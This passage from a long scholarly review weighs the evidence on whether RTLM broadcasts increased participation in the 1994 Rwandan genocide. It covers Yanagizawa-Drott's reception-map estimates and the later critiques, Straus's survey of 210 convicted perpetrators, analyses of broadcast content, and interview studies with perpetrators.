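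The Radio Rwanda test makes it less likely that radio in general, or later broadcasts about the trials, explains the result. It is weaker evidence that RTLM's content explains it. Radio Rwanda reached most of the country, so there are few villages without it for comparison, and the 95 percent interval for its effect extends to about 0.535, nearly as high as the estimate for RTLM. Radio Rwanda was also not a true placebo if, as Human Rights Watch maintains, it soon carried the same message as RTLM.

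Errors in the prosecution counts could bias the result in either direction. Where RTLM led to more deaths, fewer Tutsi survived to testify, so the courts may have prosecuted a smaller share of the guilty there, which would make the station's effect look smaller than it was. RTLM could not have influenced the trials directly, because it went off the air in July 1994.

To check his result against data that did not come from the courts, Yanagizawa-Drott used a national survey from 1999 and 2000 of about 2,400 households in 332 villages. Women who headed households reported how many children they had borne and how many had died, including children who had reached adulthood. He restricted the analysis to women who had been at least 20 in 1994. Those in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children. This relationship appeared only among households that had lived in the same village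 during the genocide. The children who died were mainly sons, which fits the killers' tendency to target men and boys.

The survey did not record when the children died, and it could include only mothers who had survived. However, it found no effect among families who moved into their villages after 1994. These families would have been exposed to anything unhealthy about the villages but not to the broadcasts there, so it is hard to attribute the deaths to a permanent feature of villages with good reception. The survey therefore supports the claim that RTLM increased violence, though it does not independently count participants.

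### Spillovers between villages

RTLM could also have affected violence in places its signal did not reach. To test this, Yanagizawa-Drott measured the share of people with reception in villages within 10 kilometres and in those 10 to 20 kilometres away. He controlled for the terrain of those villages and again compared places within the same commune.

Militia violence was higher where a larger share of people within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM. An increase of 18 percentage points in that share, or one standard deviation, was associated with about 48 percent more militia prosecutions, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 99 percent. Reception between 10 and 20 kilometres away had no detectable effect.

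When the regression includes radio reception both in a village and in neighbouring villages, the coefficient for the neighbours' reception is 2.04, about four times the 0.505 for the village's own. Per person reached, however, the effect across village boundaries was about a fifth of the effect within a village. An average village had 4,850 inhabitants, while 96,600 people lived in the villages within 10 kilometres of it, so the same increase in the share with reception exposed about twenty times as many people in the neighbouring villages.

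Yanagizawa-Drott found no evidence that radio reception in nearby villages increased individual violence. The estimate was positive but small relative to its uncertainty, so reception in one village could still have influenced ordinary civilians in neighboring ones. Reception in nearby villages also raised the militias' share of all prosecutions, which gives some support to the view that spillovers were stronger for militia violence than for individual violence.

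Errors in the predicted signal could in principle create a false spillover. If the software wrongly shows that a village has no reception, its neighbours' reception still helps indicate what people there could really hear, so part of the effect of the village's own signal is attributed to its neighbours' reception in the regression. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the size of this false effect using a study that had compared this kind of prediction with measured signals. Errors of the size found there would produce a coefficient of about 0.16 for neighbouring villages, and errors twice as severe would produce 0.42. Both figures fall below 0.53, the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the actual estimate, so faulty predictions are unlikely to account for all of it.

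### Schooling and the size of the Tutsi minority

RTLM's effect also seems to have depended on who could hear it. Schooling could have strengthened or weakened the effect. Rwandan schools taught a version of history built on ethnic stereotypes, which might have made educated listeners more receptive to the station, but people who could read also had access to at least 30 newspapers that did not follow the line of the government parties.

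Yanagizawa-Drott found that reception had a weaker effect in communes where more Hutu heads of household had attended primary school. He reports that when this share was one standard deviation higher, about six percentage points, the effect on total violence was roughly 50 percent weaker. His coefficients suggest an even steeper decline. Even the smallest estimate has six points of schooling reducing the effect by about 0.49 log points, which is close to the whole average effect of reception. The published article found similar results for literacy, and the 2009 draft reported no effect in the third of villages with the highest literacy.

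Friedman (2013), in *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide*, found that participation was higher where more Hutu were educated and where more were unemployed, so radio's weaker effect in better-educated places does not mean that these places were less violent. Educated men may have paid less attention to RTLM and still joined for other reasons. Yanagizawa-Drott's explanation, that readers could check the station against newspapers, is plausible but untested because he had no data on what people read. Schooling may also be a proxy for other differences between communes, although he controlled for one of the most obvious, wealth, using the share of houses with cement floors.

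RTLM's effect on individual violence was weaker where Tutsi made up a larger part of the population, but its effect on militia violence was not. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that ordinary civilians considered it riskier to attack a large minority. Militiamen had less to fear because they had better weapons and came in groups. RTLM also had fewer Hutu to persuade in these places, but a smaller audience should have weakened the effect on militia violence too.

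### From the coefficients to 51,000 people

To obtain a national figure, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how many people the courts would have prosecuted if no village had received RTLM. For individual violence in a village with average reception, 18.5 percent, multiplying 0.185 by the coefficient of 0.418 gives about 0.077. The village therefore had roughly 8 percent more of these prosecutions than it would have had without the station, and removing RTLM would lower its total by a little over 7 percent. He repeated this for every village, added the results and scaled them up to cover villages missing from the sample. For militia violence, he also removed the effect of reception within 10 kilometres.

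| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM | People attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,269 | 29.0 percent | about 22,400 |
| Individual | 432,557 | 6.5 percent | about 28,300 |
| Total | 509,826 | 9.9 percent | about 50,700 |

According to the 2009 draft, people could receive the signal in only about 20 percent of Rwanda, which is why a large effect in villages with full reception accounts for only a tenth of participation nationwide. The draft's estimate, based on slightly different data from 1,105 villages, was 9.3 percent, so the figure changed little in five years of revision.

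The precision of "9.9 percent" is nevertheless misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott ran the calculation 500 times, varying the coefficients within their margins of error, and the totals had a standard deviation of about 21,000 people. If the totals are normally distributed, the 95 percent range is about 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2 to 18 percent of participation. More than half of the central estimate comes from individual violence, for which the effect of reception is significant only at the 10 percent level. Reception in a militiaman's own village accounts for about 6,000 of the 22,400 people in the militia estimate, and spillovers from reception in neighbouring villages account for the rest.

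The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that politicians might have responded to the loss of the station. Hutu Power leaders could, for example, have put more effort into Radio Rwanda or local meetings, in which case removing RTLM would have prevented less violence than he estimates. On the other hand, a comparison of villages cannot detect any effect the station had on the whole country. If its broadcasts encouraged leaders in Kigali to extend the killing, their orders reached villages both with and without reception.

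The often-repeated figure of 50,000 deaths comes from extending the estimate from participants to victims. No reliable national data exist on deaths by village, so Yanagizawa-Drott could not estimate RTLM's effect on deaths directly. He instead assumed that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, so that a tenth of participation corresponded to a tenth of the deaths, and applied that share to a conservative total of 500,000 dead. He calls the assumption speculative and the uncertainty high.

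There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 50,000 deaths, though they don't provide a better one. Militias and other armed groups were a small minority of the perpetrators but probably did most of the killing, according to work by Straus that Yanagizawa-Drott cites. Since Yanagizawa-Drott finds the largest effect among militias, RTLM might have caused more than 50,000 deaths. But attacking groups were often large, averaging 116 people in Straus's study, so one more man did not necessarily mean one more death.

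### Radio and recruitment in person

The spillovers do not show how RTLM affected militias in places that could not receive it. Yanagizawa-Drott considers two explanations most plausible, but his data cannot distinguish between them. Militiamen who responded to the broadcasts may have drawn in others by their example and by making attacks safer to join, or information from the radio may have spread from one militia to another.

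He used interviews with perpetrators by Straus and by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld to choose a likely account of events. In his reading, RTLM persuaded "a limited number of key agents of the local elite", who then recruited men in neighbouring villages through "face-to-face mobilization". One killer told Hatzfeld that Interahamwe from surrounding areas arrived in motor vehicles to lead the larger operations. Another described the enthusiasm of reinforcements from other hills as "the toughest pressure the organization put on us".

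On this account, radio and local authorities were successive steps in one process. If a listener recruited men in the next valley, the study attributes their participation to RTLM. But an interviewer who asked those men why they joined would hear about the visitor and might reasonably conclude that radio had little to do with it.

Local authorities may also have played a larger part in the spillovers than the label "militia violence" suggests. Category 1 included officials, so some of the people he counts as militia members may have been councilors or party leaders in the receiving village.

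The interviews support Yanagizawa-Drott's claim that outsiders came and put pressure on local men, a process that Rogall examined separately in a study of visiting militias. They give less support to his claim that RTLM mobilized those outsiders, because neither of Hatzfeld's two killers said so. He relies instead on Straus's evidence that broadcasts encouraged some hardliners, and on the statistical association between reception in one village and prosecutions in the next.

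## Tests of the radio-reception estimate

Yanagizawa-Drott could measure where people could receive RTLM, but not who listened to it. Later researchers questioned his use of reception as a proxy for listening, retested his data, and collected new measures of coverage and participation. Their results mostly count against an effect on how many people took part, although some evidence suggests that the killing began sooner where the station had coverage.

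### Whether reception tracks listening

Danning (2018) argued in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that a reception map may be a poor guide to who heard the broadcasts. Researchers have checked this link in other countries. One study compared predicted signal strength in pre-war Germany with the number of radio subscriptions. Another surveyed people in Croatia within range of Serbian broadcasts and found that many of them listened. No such data exist for RTLM.

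There was also little research on how Rwandans listened to radio before the genocide, so Danning drew mainly on research from Zambia and Kenya. Zambians in the 1990s took portable radios to fields, markets and offices, and rural men were 1.5 times as likely to listen as rural women. The limited evidence from Rwanda is similar. People listened in bars, taxis and markets, and those without a radio went to someone else's house. One militiaman spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what RTLM had said. Charles Mironko, who interviewed 100 perpetrators, found that many had not listened to the station but had often heard its messages from others.

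Farming could have further reduced the differences in reception between villages. Most of Rwanda's cultivated land is on slopes, so people may have worked higher up than they lived, and reception is usually better at higher elevations. In Runyinya commune, for example, the signal covered about 5 percent of one village and 13 percent of another. Danning points out that if the residents of both worked in high fields, they may have heard RTLM about equally often. Such small differences are common in the data. The signal covered 10 percent of the land or less in half of the 1,065 villages, and at least half of the land in only 104.

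Danning also finds it suspicious that 34 percent of households owned a radio while only 19.8 percent of the population had RTLM reception. This is a weak argument because the ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM went on the air. Rwandans had bought those radios to hear other stations, chiefly Radio Rwanda, which reached most of the country.

### What errors in measuring listening would do

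Even if Danning is right about listening habits, it does not follow that the estimate of RTLM's effect is too high. Random errors in a measure of exposure normally make its estimated effect too small, because they mix exposed and unexposed villages together. In the simplest case:

measured coefficient = h × true coefficient

Here h is the variance of true exposure divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. It is 1 if there are no errors and falls towards 0 as they grow. Counting only errors in predicting the signal, Yanagizawa-Drott puts h at about 0.8, so a measured coefficient of 0.5 would correspond to a true one of about 0.62. If people's movements added enough random error to lower h to 0.5, the true coefficient would be 1.0.

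Shared listening and word of mouth would also lead the study to understate RTLM's total effect. Suppose that 60 percent of people in a village with full reception heard the station's messages, and that 30 percent did in a village with no reception, because they visited friends or heard rumours. Comparing the two villages would capture only the effect of the 30-point difference. The national calculation would then attribute no participation in the second village to broadcasts received there, even though 30 percent of its people had heard the messages.

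This defence fails if the errors are related to some other cause of violence. Danning points to a government programme that encouraged rural families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms before the genocide. Their choice may have depended on the local terrain, which also affects the software's predictions. The errors would then be systematic and could push the estimate up or down. Yanagizawa-Drott's controls for altitude and ruggedness should remove some of this bias, and Danning does not show that the bias made the estimate too high.

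The spillovers are weaker evidence of face-to-face mobilization than they first appear, because people moved between villages. Someone who walked to the next village to listen would appear in the data as radio affecting a village without reception. Danning also notes that gacaca courts tried crimes where they had occurred, not where the accused lived. If a militiaman heard a name on the radio at home and hunted that person in the next village, his prosecution counted towards the next village's total. RTLM would have contributed to that crime even though nobody had recruited anyone.

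### Disputed facts about the stations and villages

Sources disagree about the power of RTLM's transmitter on Mount Muhe. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 1,000 watts came from the state broadcasting agency. Straus cites a Rwandan radio technician who testified at the Media Trial that the transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali. A signal's power density falls with the square of distance in open space, so a tenfold cut in power reduces the range to about a third.

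If the technician was right, the map shows reception in many western villages that had none, and it is hard to explain why those villages had more prosecutions. The agency's figure seems more reliable because it came with other technical details, such as the antenna's height and frequency. But the agency did not know the antenna's exact position, so Yanagizawa-Drott had to work it out from the altitude.

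The size of the villages is easier to settle. Danning calls them cells, because the law established gacaca courts at that level. Yanagizawa-Drott's 2009 draft identifies them as administrative sectors, and the population figures support this. The villages averaged about 4,850 people, whereas a cell had about 1,000. At that average, the country's 1,513 villages would have held 7.3 million people, close to Rwanda's population at the time.

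The mistake does not affect Danning's calculations, which use the same data under a different name, but it weakens the argument about movement. The median village covered 10.6 square kilometres, making it a little over three kilometres across. A farmer who climbed to a high field or visited a neighbour's house to listen would often have stayed within the village.

Yanagizawa-Drott's placebo test is also open to some doubt, because researchers have rarely studied what Radio Rwanda broadcast. *Studying "Radio Machete"* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019) reviewed nine studies of the content of Rwandan radio and found that seven had examined only RTLM.

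### Danning's test of prediction

Danning also used cross-validation to test whether reception helps to predict participation. Danning divided the villages at random into four groups, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three of them, and compared its predictions with the actual number of prosecutions in the fourth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. Danning did this for 100 random divisions, with and without RTLM reception in the model.

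The accuracy score is the probability that the model correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen villages had more prosecutions. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Type of violence | Accuracy with RTLM reception | Accuracy without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.202 |
| Militia | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.456 |
| Individual | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.143 |

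Leaving out radio made almost no difference, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Danning concluded that either reception was a poor measure of listening or listening did not increase participation.

A real effect could produce the same result if it was small compared with the other differences between villages. The model already includes the communes, which account for 72 percent of the variation in reception, and the standard deviation of the remaining variation is about 12 percentage points. With a coefficient of 0.484, a difference of that size changes the number of prosecutions by about 6 percent. Villages averaged 389 prosecutions with a standard deviation of 329, so a 6 percent adjustment would seldom change which of two villages the model ranked higher. Danning's scores are therefore about what one would expect whether RTLM had the effect Yanagizawa-Drott estimated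 or no effect.

Danning wrote the article as an employee of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organization, in a position funded by the John Templeton Foundation. FIRE had an interest in the result because people who favour restrictions on hate speech often cite Rwanda. In FIRE's summary for general readers, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, Danning went further than in the article, writing that if reception does not improve predictions it is "unlikely to cause violence". Danning also acknowledged there that the finding does not prove RTLM had no effect. Danning published the data and code, so others can check the calculations. The main weakness is the inference from prediction to cause.

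### Comparing communes and dating the first attacks

Results can change when researchers compare larger areas. Nyseth Brehm (2017), in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, compared 142 communes. According to Danning, she found no significant relationship between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, and radio ownership did not significantly change this result. More people died in communes where fewer people were married or had formal jobs and where more were educated. Nyseth Brehm takes low marriage and employment as signs of weak community ties and social control.

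Nyseth Brehm and Yanagizawa-Drott measured different outcomes, although Danning presents Nyseth Brehm's study as an analysis of Yanagizawa-Drott's data at a higher level. Nyseth Brehm studied the number of people killed in each commune, which ranged from 100 to 55,000, whereas Yanagizawa-Drott counted people prosecuted. RTLM could have drawn more men into the attacking groups without increasing the number of victims.

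Comparing communes also brings back the problem that the hills were meant to solve. RTLM's main transmitter stood in an area with few Tutsi, which could hide an effect of radio unless the controls fully account for it. But comparing communes can detect any effect that RTLM had through bourgmestres, which Yanagizawa-Drott's design removes. Nyseth Brehm's result shows no sign of such an effect, though 142 communes are a small sample for detecting one.

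A more serious challenge came from the same sociologist, who now publishes as Nyseth Nzitatira. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) collected new data on RTLM's coverage and used measures of coverage and participation that they describe as more accurate than those in earlier studies. They found no significant association between coverage and participation, a result that held across many versions of their model.

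This result carries more weight than Danning's test because it concerns the size of participation itself. It also weakens the argument that errors in the reception data had hidden part of RTLM's effect, since better measurement should make a real effect easier to find. The lack of a significant association does not rule out a small effect. A small effect would also be consistent with Yanagizawa-Drott's study, since his confidence interval for full reception begins at an increase of only about 2 percent. His central estimate, an increase of about 62 percent, is harder to reconcile with the newer findings.

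Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found that areas with RTLM coverage were more likely to experience violence immediately. According to Danning, Nyseth Brehm's 2014 doctoral dissertation had already linked greater coverage to earlier violence at the commune level. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues suggest that information from the radio helped create a critical mass of people who began the killing locally. On this view, RTLM made the first attacks happen sooner, but the number of people who eventually joined depended on other things.

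This finding is also hard to interpret because the transmitters were in Kigali and the heartland of Hutu Power, where early violence would have been likely even if nobody had listened to the radio. The link between radio coverage and when violence began is therefore convincing only to the extent that the analysis separates RTLM's influence from that of the soldiers, militias and officials in the same places.

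### Who was in Category 1

Yanagizawa-Drott found his largest effect on "militia violence", attributing 29 percent of it to RTLM. That label covers everyone prosecuted in Category 1. He argues that at village level the category typically meant members of local militias such as the Interahamwe, but it also included officials and other leaders. Danning notes that it also included people accused of rape or sexual torture, who could be ordinary civilians.

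An average village had one elected councilor and about five cells, each with a committee of five, for a total of about 26 officials. Courts prosecuted an average of 59 people per village in Category 1. Even if all of these officials were among them, they would have made up less than half, so Yanagizawa-Drott may be right that most were militiamen. But this rough count leaves out party leaders, notables and the *nyumbakumi*, each of whom looked after ten households. If they are counted as local authorities too, local authorities could have been a large part of the category.

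Any effect of RTLM on "militia violence" may therefore have come partly through local authorities. RTLM might have persuaded a councilor that the new government wanted Tutsi dead, or given a party leader the confidence to call a meeting. Since the estimate compares villages under the same bourgmestre, these authorities would be councilors, cell officials and party leaders.

The legal definition might also have affected the count more directly, because someone who repeated RTLM's messages to his neighbours could later be accused of instigating the genocide, which would move him from Category 2 to Category 1. Reception could then increase the number of "militia" prosecutions without adding any participants. To find out how much of the effect involved officials, militiamen or others, researchers would need the charges and positions of the people in Category 1, not just their number.

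### Whether radio changes beliefs or perceived norms

After the genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested how radio influences Rwandans by randomly assigning communities to listen to either a soap opera about reconciliation or a programme about health. According to Blouin and Mukand's *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), participants listened to four 20-minute segments once a month for a year. Those who heard the reconciliation programme became more tolerant of dissent and more open to marriage between ethnic groups. Paluck concluded in 2009 that the programme had done little to change their personal beliefs but had changed their perceptions of social norms, meaning what they thought other people did and approved of.

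Paluck's result fits the idea that RTLM could have increased participation without making listeners hate Tutsi. But her experiment took place in peacetime, and its participants listened in organized groups to broadcasts that promoted tolerance. It shows that radio could change perceived norms in Rwanda, but it doesn't show that RTLM did so in 1994 or that such a change would have been enough to make people kill.

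Blouin and Mukand studied 438 people in 52 villages, using differences in radio reception caused by hills to measure the effect of Radio Rwanda, which by then broadcast the new government's message of national unity. People in villages with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other ethnic group as a partner for a task. In a trust game, where players decide how much money to entrust to someone else, they also offered 47 percent more across ethnic lines, even when nobody else could see their offers. The private offers suggest that people's attitudes had changed and that they were not just saying what the government wanted to hear.

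Blouin and Mukand's results also bear on Danning's critique. People in Rwanda behaved differently depending on whether hills blocked a radio signal, which should not have happened if shared listening had completely evened out exposure. However, Blouin and Mukand studied Radio Rwanda after years of official campaigning, and listening habits may have been different in the nine months RTLM broadcast before the genocide.

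Radio's influence may also depend on what its audience already thinks. Danning cites research on Nazi Germany, where antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of strong antisemitism but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a short comment on Yanagizawa-Drott's draft, made the related point that an average effect across villages cannot disprove Straus's claim that RTLM's messages mattered only in a broader context of violence. All the villages compared were in a country at war whose government supported the killing, so the estimate measures what radio added under those conditions, not what it could have done without them.

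## The survey of 210 convicted perpetrators

In 2002 Straus asked 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons how they had come to join an attack, which reception maps and court records cannot show. Most said that someone had recruited them in person, and only a minority thought that radio had led them to take part. Their answers are central to the argument that local authorities and face-to-face mobilization mattered more than RTLM.

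### Whom Straus interviewed

When Straus began his doctoral research, scholars attributed mass participation to ethnic hatred, poverty, land shortage, a habit of obedience or radio propaganda, mostly without systematic evidence about the participants. *Studying Perpetrators* (Straus 2017) describes an early interview with a confessed killer in which he became so nervous that he blurted out "So why did you kill someone?" He learned nothing from the question and found that indirect ones worked better.

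The survey covered 15 prisons across the country. Straus chose respondents at random from men who had confessed and whose legal hearings were over. He spent six months in the prisons, and during the same fieldwork he also studied how the genocide unfolded in five communes.

Straus chose inmates at random, which kept him from favouring talkative or contrite ones, but the sample was representative only of prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced. He thinks these men were less violent on average than perpetrators as a whole, because some of the worst killers had probably never come back from Congo, had refused to confess or had died in revenge killings. He interviewed no women and did not focus on sexual violence.

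He also had no comparison group of people who had stayed out of the killing. His university's ethics board did not allow systematic research on them, and in 2002 it was hard to tell who outside the prisons was innocent. He instead compared his respondents with census figures and found them ordinary in age, marital status, fatherhood and education. This surprised him because he had expected monsters with a racist understanding of Rwandan history. He acknowledges that census figures cannot explain why one man joined and his neighbour did not.

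### How the men said they joined

The respondents described a similar sequence in much of the country. Local elites and violent young men formed a core group, which then recruited a much larger number of Hutu men for manhunts and roadblocks. The recruiters usually went from house to house or approached men at markets, in small trading centres and in bars. Local authorities also called meetings to recruit men. According to Straus, the men most often said they had joined after a request or order from someone in authority, a local notable or a group of violent men.

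The perpetrators gave many reasons for agreeing to take part. Some said that other Hutu had threatened or forced them, and some said they had obeyed. Others mentioned fear of the war, anger, revenge, a quarrel with a neighbour, or the chance to loot or gain land. In *The Order of Genocide*, his 2006 book on this research, Straus gives most weight to fear and to intimidation among Hutu, and treats ethnicity as a background condition.

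These accounts are more reliable about how recruitment happened than about why it worked. A councilor's visit took place at a particular time and in front of other people, so a researcher can ask the neighbours about it, but there is no similar way to check whether the man who opened the door was afraid.

Straus remains uneasy about the men's motives and writes that something in their stories "just does not add up". When he pressed them on how they could have killed, some said that the Tutsi was the enemy and that this was the law. Others said that they had lost their minds or that the devil had seized them. They did not say that they had thought of Tutsi as less than human, and many had known them as neighbours, relatives or mentors. Fear and pressure from others persuasively explain why a man would join a group, but they explain less well why he went out again on later days and killed children.

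Emilie Caspar analysed interviews with former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia and found that many in both countries said they had simply followed orders, although some also mentioned coercion, fear for their own lives and hateful propaganda. Obedience may have been important in both genocides, but it is also the most obvious excuse for a perpetrator to give.

### What they said about radio

Straus's most direct question about radio was "Did the radio lead you to take part in the attacks?" About 85 percent of the 176 men who answered said no, and 15 percent said yes. When he asked for the most important reason they had taken part, many said that "the authorities" had instructed them, and none named radio broadcasts. No one named radio as the main reason for the genocide either.

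Fifteen percent of 176 is about 26 men. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share among such prisoners could be between 10 and 20 percent. The figure also leaves out 34 members of the sample. Depending on how they would have answered, the share of the whole sample could be from 12 to 29 percent.

The answers show that most participants did not believe a broadcast had recruited them, since 85 percent said no. They do not contradict Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that RTLM caused a tenth of participation, which is lower than the share of prisoners who said radio had led them to take part. The two figures also measure different things, because a man could sincerely credit a broadcast with a decision he would have made anyway, and the survey question covered Radio Rwanda as well as RTLM.

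RTLM's limited range also makes a majority of "no" answers unsurprising. If Yanagizawa-Drott's map is right, only about a fifth of Rwandans lived where they could receive the station. If RTLM had persuaded every perpetrator within range and none outside it, and perpetrators were spread across the country like everyone else, about four-fifths of a national sample would still have said no. The survey is therefore much better evidence about how most men entered the genocide than about how RTLM affected its listeners.

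Straus looked for that effect by comparing his respondents. Younger men and men who listened to RTLM were more likely to say that radio had incited them. When he considered age, listening and radio ownership together, age and listening remained statistically significant but ownership did not. RTLM listeners who owned a radio also tended to hold more negative and racialist views of Tutsi.

Men who said that radio had incited them had committed more violence than the other respondents and were more likely to have been leaders of the killing. This held after Straus controlled for listening, radio ownership and the other motives the men gave. He cautions that men who already hated Tutsi may have sought out RTLM, and that men already inclined to extreme violence may have been more apt to find its broadcasts inspiring. He concludes that the station at least plausibly reinforced such attitudes and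 spurred some of the most violent perpetrators.

If so, the survey probably understates the share of perpetrators whom radio incited. By Straus's account, the sample contains too few of the most violent men, who most often said that radio had incited them. In a sample with more militia leaders, many of whom had fled to Congo, the share who said this would probably have been higher than 15 percent. The size of the difference is unknown, but it may have been small because militia leaders were a small minority of all participants.

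The respondents' explanations make it harder to separate the influence of radio from that of the authorities. Many men who denied that radio had influenced them said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. Those who said radio had incited them explained that it told them what the authorities wanted, repeated what officials were saying in person and identified the Tutsi as the enemy. A man who said he took part because "the authorities" told him to may therefore have meant a radio announcement as well as a visit from his councilor.

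### RTLM's range and the first attacks

Straus also tested whether RTLM could explain when the killing began. He collected starting dates for about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes. He did not know exactly how far the station's signal reached, so he tried four possible ranges and checked whether violence had begun earliest in the places each one covered.

| Assumed range of RTLM | Where violence should have begun first | What the dates show |
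|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Everywhere at the same time | Some regions began at once, others two weeks or more later |
| Kigali and its surroundings | Kigali and nearby parts of Kigali Rural, Byumba and Gitarama prefectures | Early, middle and late starts within this area |
| Kigali and the area around Mount Muhe, as a technician testified at the Media Trial | Those two areas | Mostly early starts within range, but early starts in many places outside it too |
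| Kigali and the lower, flatter parts of the country | The lowlands | Early or middle starts in the three highest prefectures, and every kind of start in the lowest |

He concludes that none of the four clearly supports the usual view and that some contradict it. However, some of these results are weaker evidence than others. The last model assumes that FM reception was poor in high, hilly country, although reception is often better on high ground. Two of the three highest prefectures, Gisenyi and Ruhengeri, are in the north-west, where RTLM had its Mount Muhe transmitter. Early violence there is what one would expect if the station had hastened the killing.

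The third model, the only one based on testimony about the transmitters, fits the dates fairly well within RTLM's range. The early starts elsewhere show that violence could begin at once without the station, but the station may still have made a difference where people could hear it. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues, with better coverage data, later found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas within range.

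The national model tests the very strong claim that a broadcast was enough by itself to start the killing. Everyone would have started at the same moment only if that were true. If a willing bourgmestre was also needed, the killing would have begun later in communes where officials held out, even if people there had heard the same programmes. The dates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that RTLM alone set off the genocide across the country, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it helped.

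### What RTLM was broadcasting in April

A broadcast can only have contributed to killings that came after it. Straus divided the genocide into a "high" period, from 6 April to 7 May, when most of the killing took place, and a "low" period, from 8 May to early July. He then examined the ICTR's transcripts of 34 RTLM broadcasts, which covered about 34 hours of airtime in 973 pages. He counted calls to be vigilant, to fight or kill, and to defend the nation or oneself, as well as uses of the words "exterminate" and *inyenzi*.

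He found hateful and inciting messages in the high period, but they were not overwhelmingly frequent. They became more common and more virulent in the low period. Many of the broadcasts cited in the tribunal's judgment also date from 13 May or later. If RTLM was most extreme after most of the victims had been killed, its worst broadcasts cannot explain most of the killing.

Only four of the 34 transcripts came from the high period, too few to show what a station broadcast over a month. Nine came from before the genocide, ten came from the low period, and eleven had no date. Straus acknowledges that more virulent programmes may have gone unrecorded or been lost, and he gives this as one reason for turning to interviews.

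Mary Kimani, a journalist who covered the Media Trial, examined 72 transcripts for her chapter in Thompson's *The Media and the Rwanda Genocide* (2007). She too found that RTLM became more extreme over time, but she judged it already very extreme in April. Inflammatory content began to increase in January, rose to new levels after the president's death, and kept rising until June as the RPF gained ground. She found clear calls for extermination in broadcasts from about 11 April to mid-May, sometimes with the names of people to be attacked.

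Of all the items Kimani coded, 9 percent were direct calls for extermination and another 14 percent were appeals to Hutu to fight or kill. Fewer than 1 percent were statements that not all Tutsi were enemies and that the two groups should live together. The station's own announcers made most of the inflammatory statements, usually in long monologues.

Kimani's larger sample also consists of whatever recordings happened to survive, so her percentages don't reliably measure RTLM's total output. Still, her account of April weakens Straus's argument from content. If the station was urging violence while most of the killing was going on, it doesn't matter that its broadcasts became worse in June.

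### Interviews by Mironko, Li and Hatzfeld

Other researchers who interviewed perpetrators also heard a great deal about soldiers, leaders and neighbours, but formed different impressions of radio. The anthropologist Charles Mironko, who also contributed to Thompson's collection, talked with nearly 100 confessed perpetrators in six prisons in 2000. Many began by saying that they knew nothing about RTLM. They told him that they were farmers and had no radio, no batteries or too little schooling to follow the broadcasts. "I was a cultivator, so what can I tell you about it?" said a prisoner in Kigali.

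The prisoners often knew more than they first said. A man in Butare prison said that he had never owned a radio, then recalled that RTLM was the station that told people to "work", and that this meant killing Tutsi. He had learned this from conversation. Nearly all the prisoners remembered a radio announcement after the president's death that everyone should stay where they were. Mironko attributes it to RTLM, but some of the men may have heard the interim government's curfew announcement on Radio Rwanda, which reached far more of the country.

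Mironko nevertheless concluded that the information alone had not made these men kill. A prisoner in Ruhengeri, who had owned a small radio, told him that merely hearing the broadcasts could do nothing and that soldiers had forced people to take part. By his account, the broadcasts reported what the soldiers were already doing and showed that it had official approval, and people accepted the killing "because the leadership supported it".

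Darryl Li, whose study is also in Thompson's collection, found that radio was much more central to daily life. In the summer of 2000 he interviewed about 30 prisoners who had admitted taking part and about 60 farmers. One prisoner told him that any farmer who denied listening to RTLM was lying. Li heard that groups of up to 100 people gathered outdoors to listen and then planned the next day's searches and patrols. When he asked a man whether this had happened every day, the man replied, "Of course. It was work. It was to know what to do."

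RTLM's announcers used the word "work" as a euphemism for killing. Li argues that this drew on umuganda, the communal labor that had taught Rwandans to turn out when the state required it. Noël Hitimana had spent years on Radio Rwanda greeting farmers and their home areas at dawn, and at RTLM he kept the same friendly manner while denouncing people by name. In Li's view, such familiar habits helped make the genocide feel like an ordinary part of the day.

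He does not think listeners simply did as RTLM told them. Many remembered comparing stations, arguing about the news and doubting what they heard. Local notables also helped spread the broadcasts. One prisoner said that bourgmestres and educated people explained the French-language programmes of Georges Ruggiu, RTLM's Belgian announcer, to those who could not follow them.

Li and Mironko probably disagree about listening partly because they spoke to different people. Li was studying RTLM's audience and sought out former listeners, while Mironko spoke to rural prisoners who had some reason to deny listening. Mironko suspected that some wanted to distance themselves from the local elites who had led the killing. Li did not speak Kinyarwanda, worked through interpreters and had only three months. He also believed that RTLM could be heard almost everywhere from early 1994, which is hard to reconcile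 with Yanagizawa-Drott's map.

For his book *Machete Season*, the journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed at length ten convicted men from Nyamata, south of Kigali. His interpreter had known the group before the genocide, so they are not a representative sample, but their accounts are detailed. The American Prospect notes that their words reached English by way of French. According to *Willing Executioners*, The Nation's review of the book, local authorities gave the orders, militias reinforced those orders, and the men then hunted Tutsi in the nearby marshes day after day. By mid-May, only about 9,000 of Nyamata's 59,000 Tutsi were still alive.

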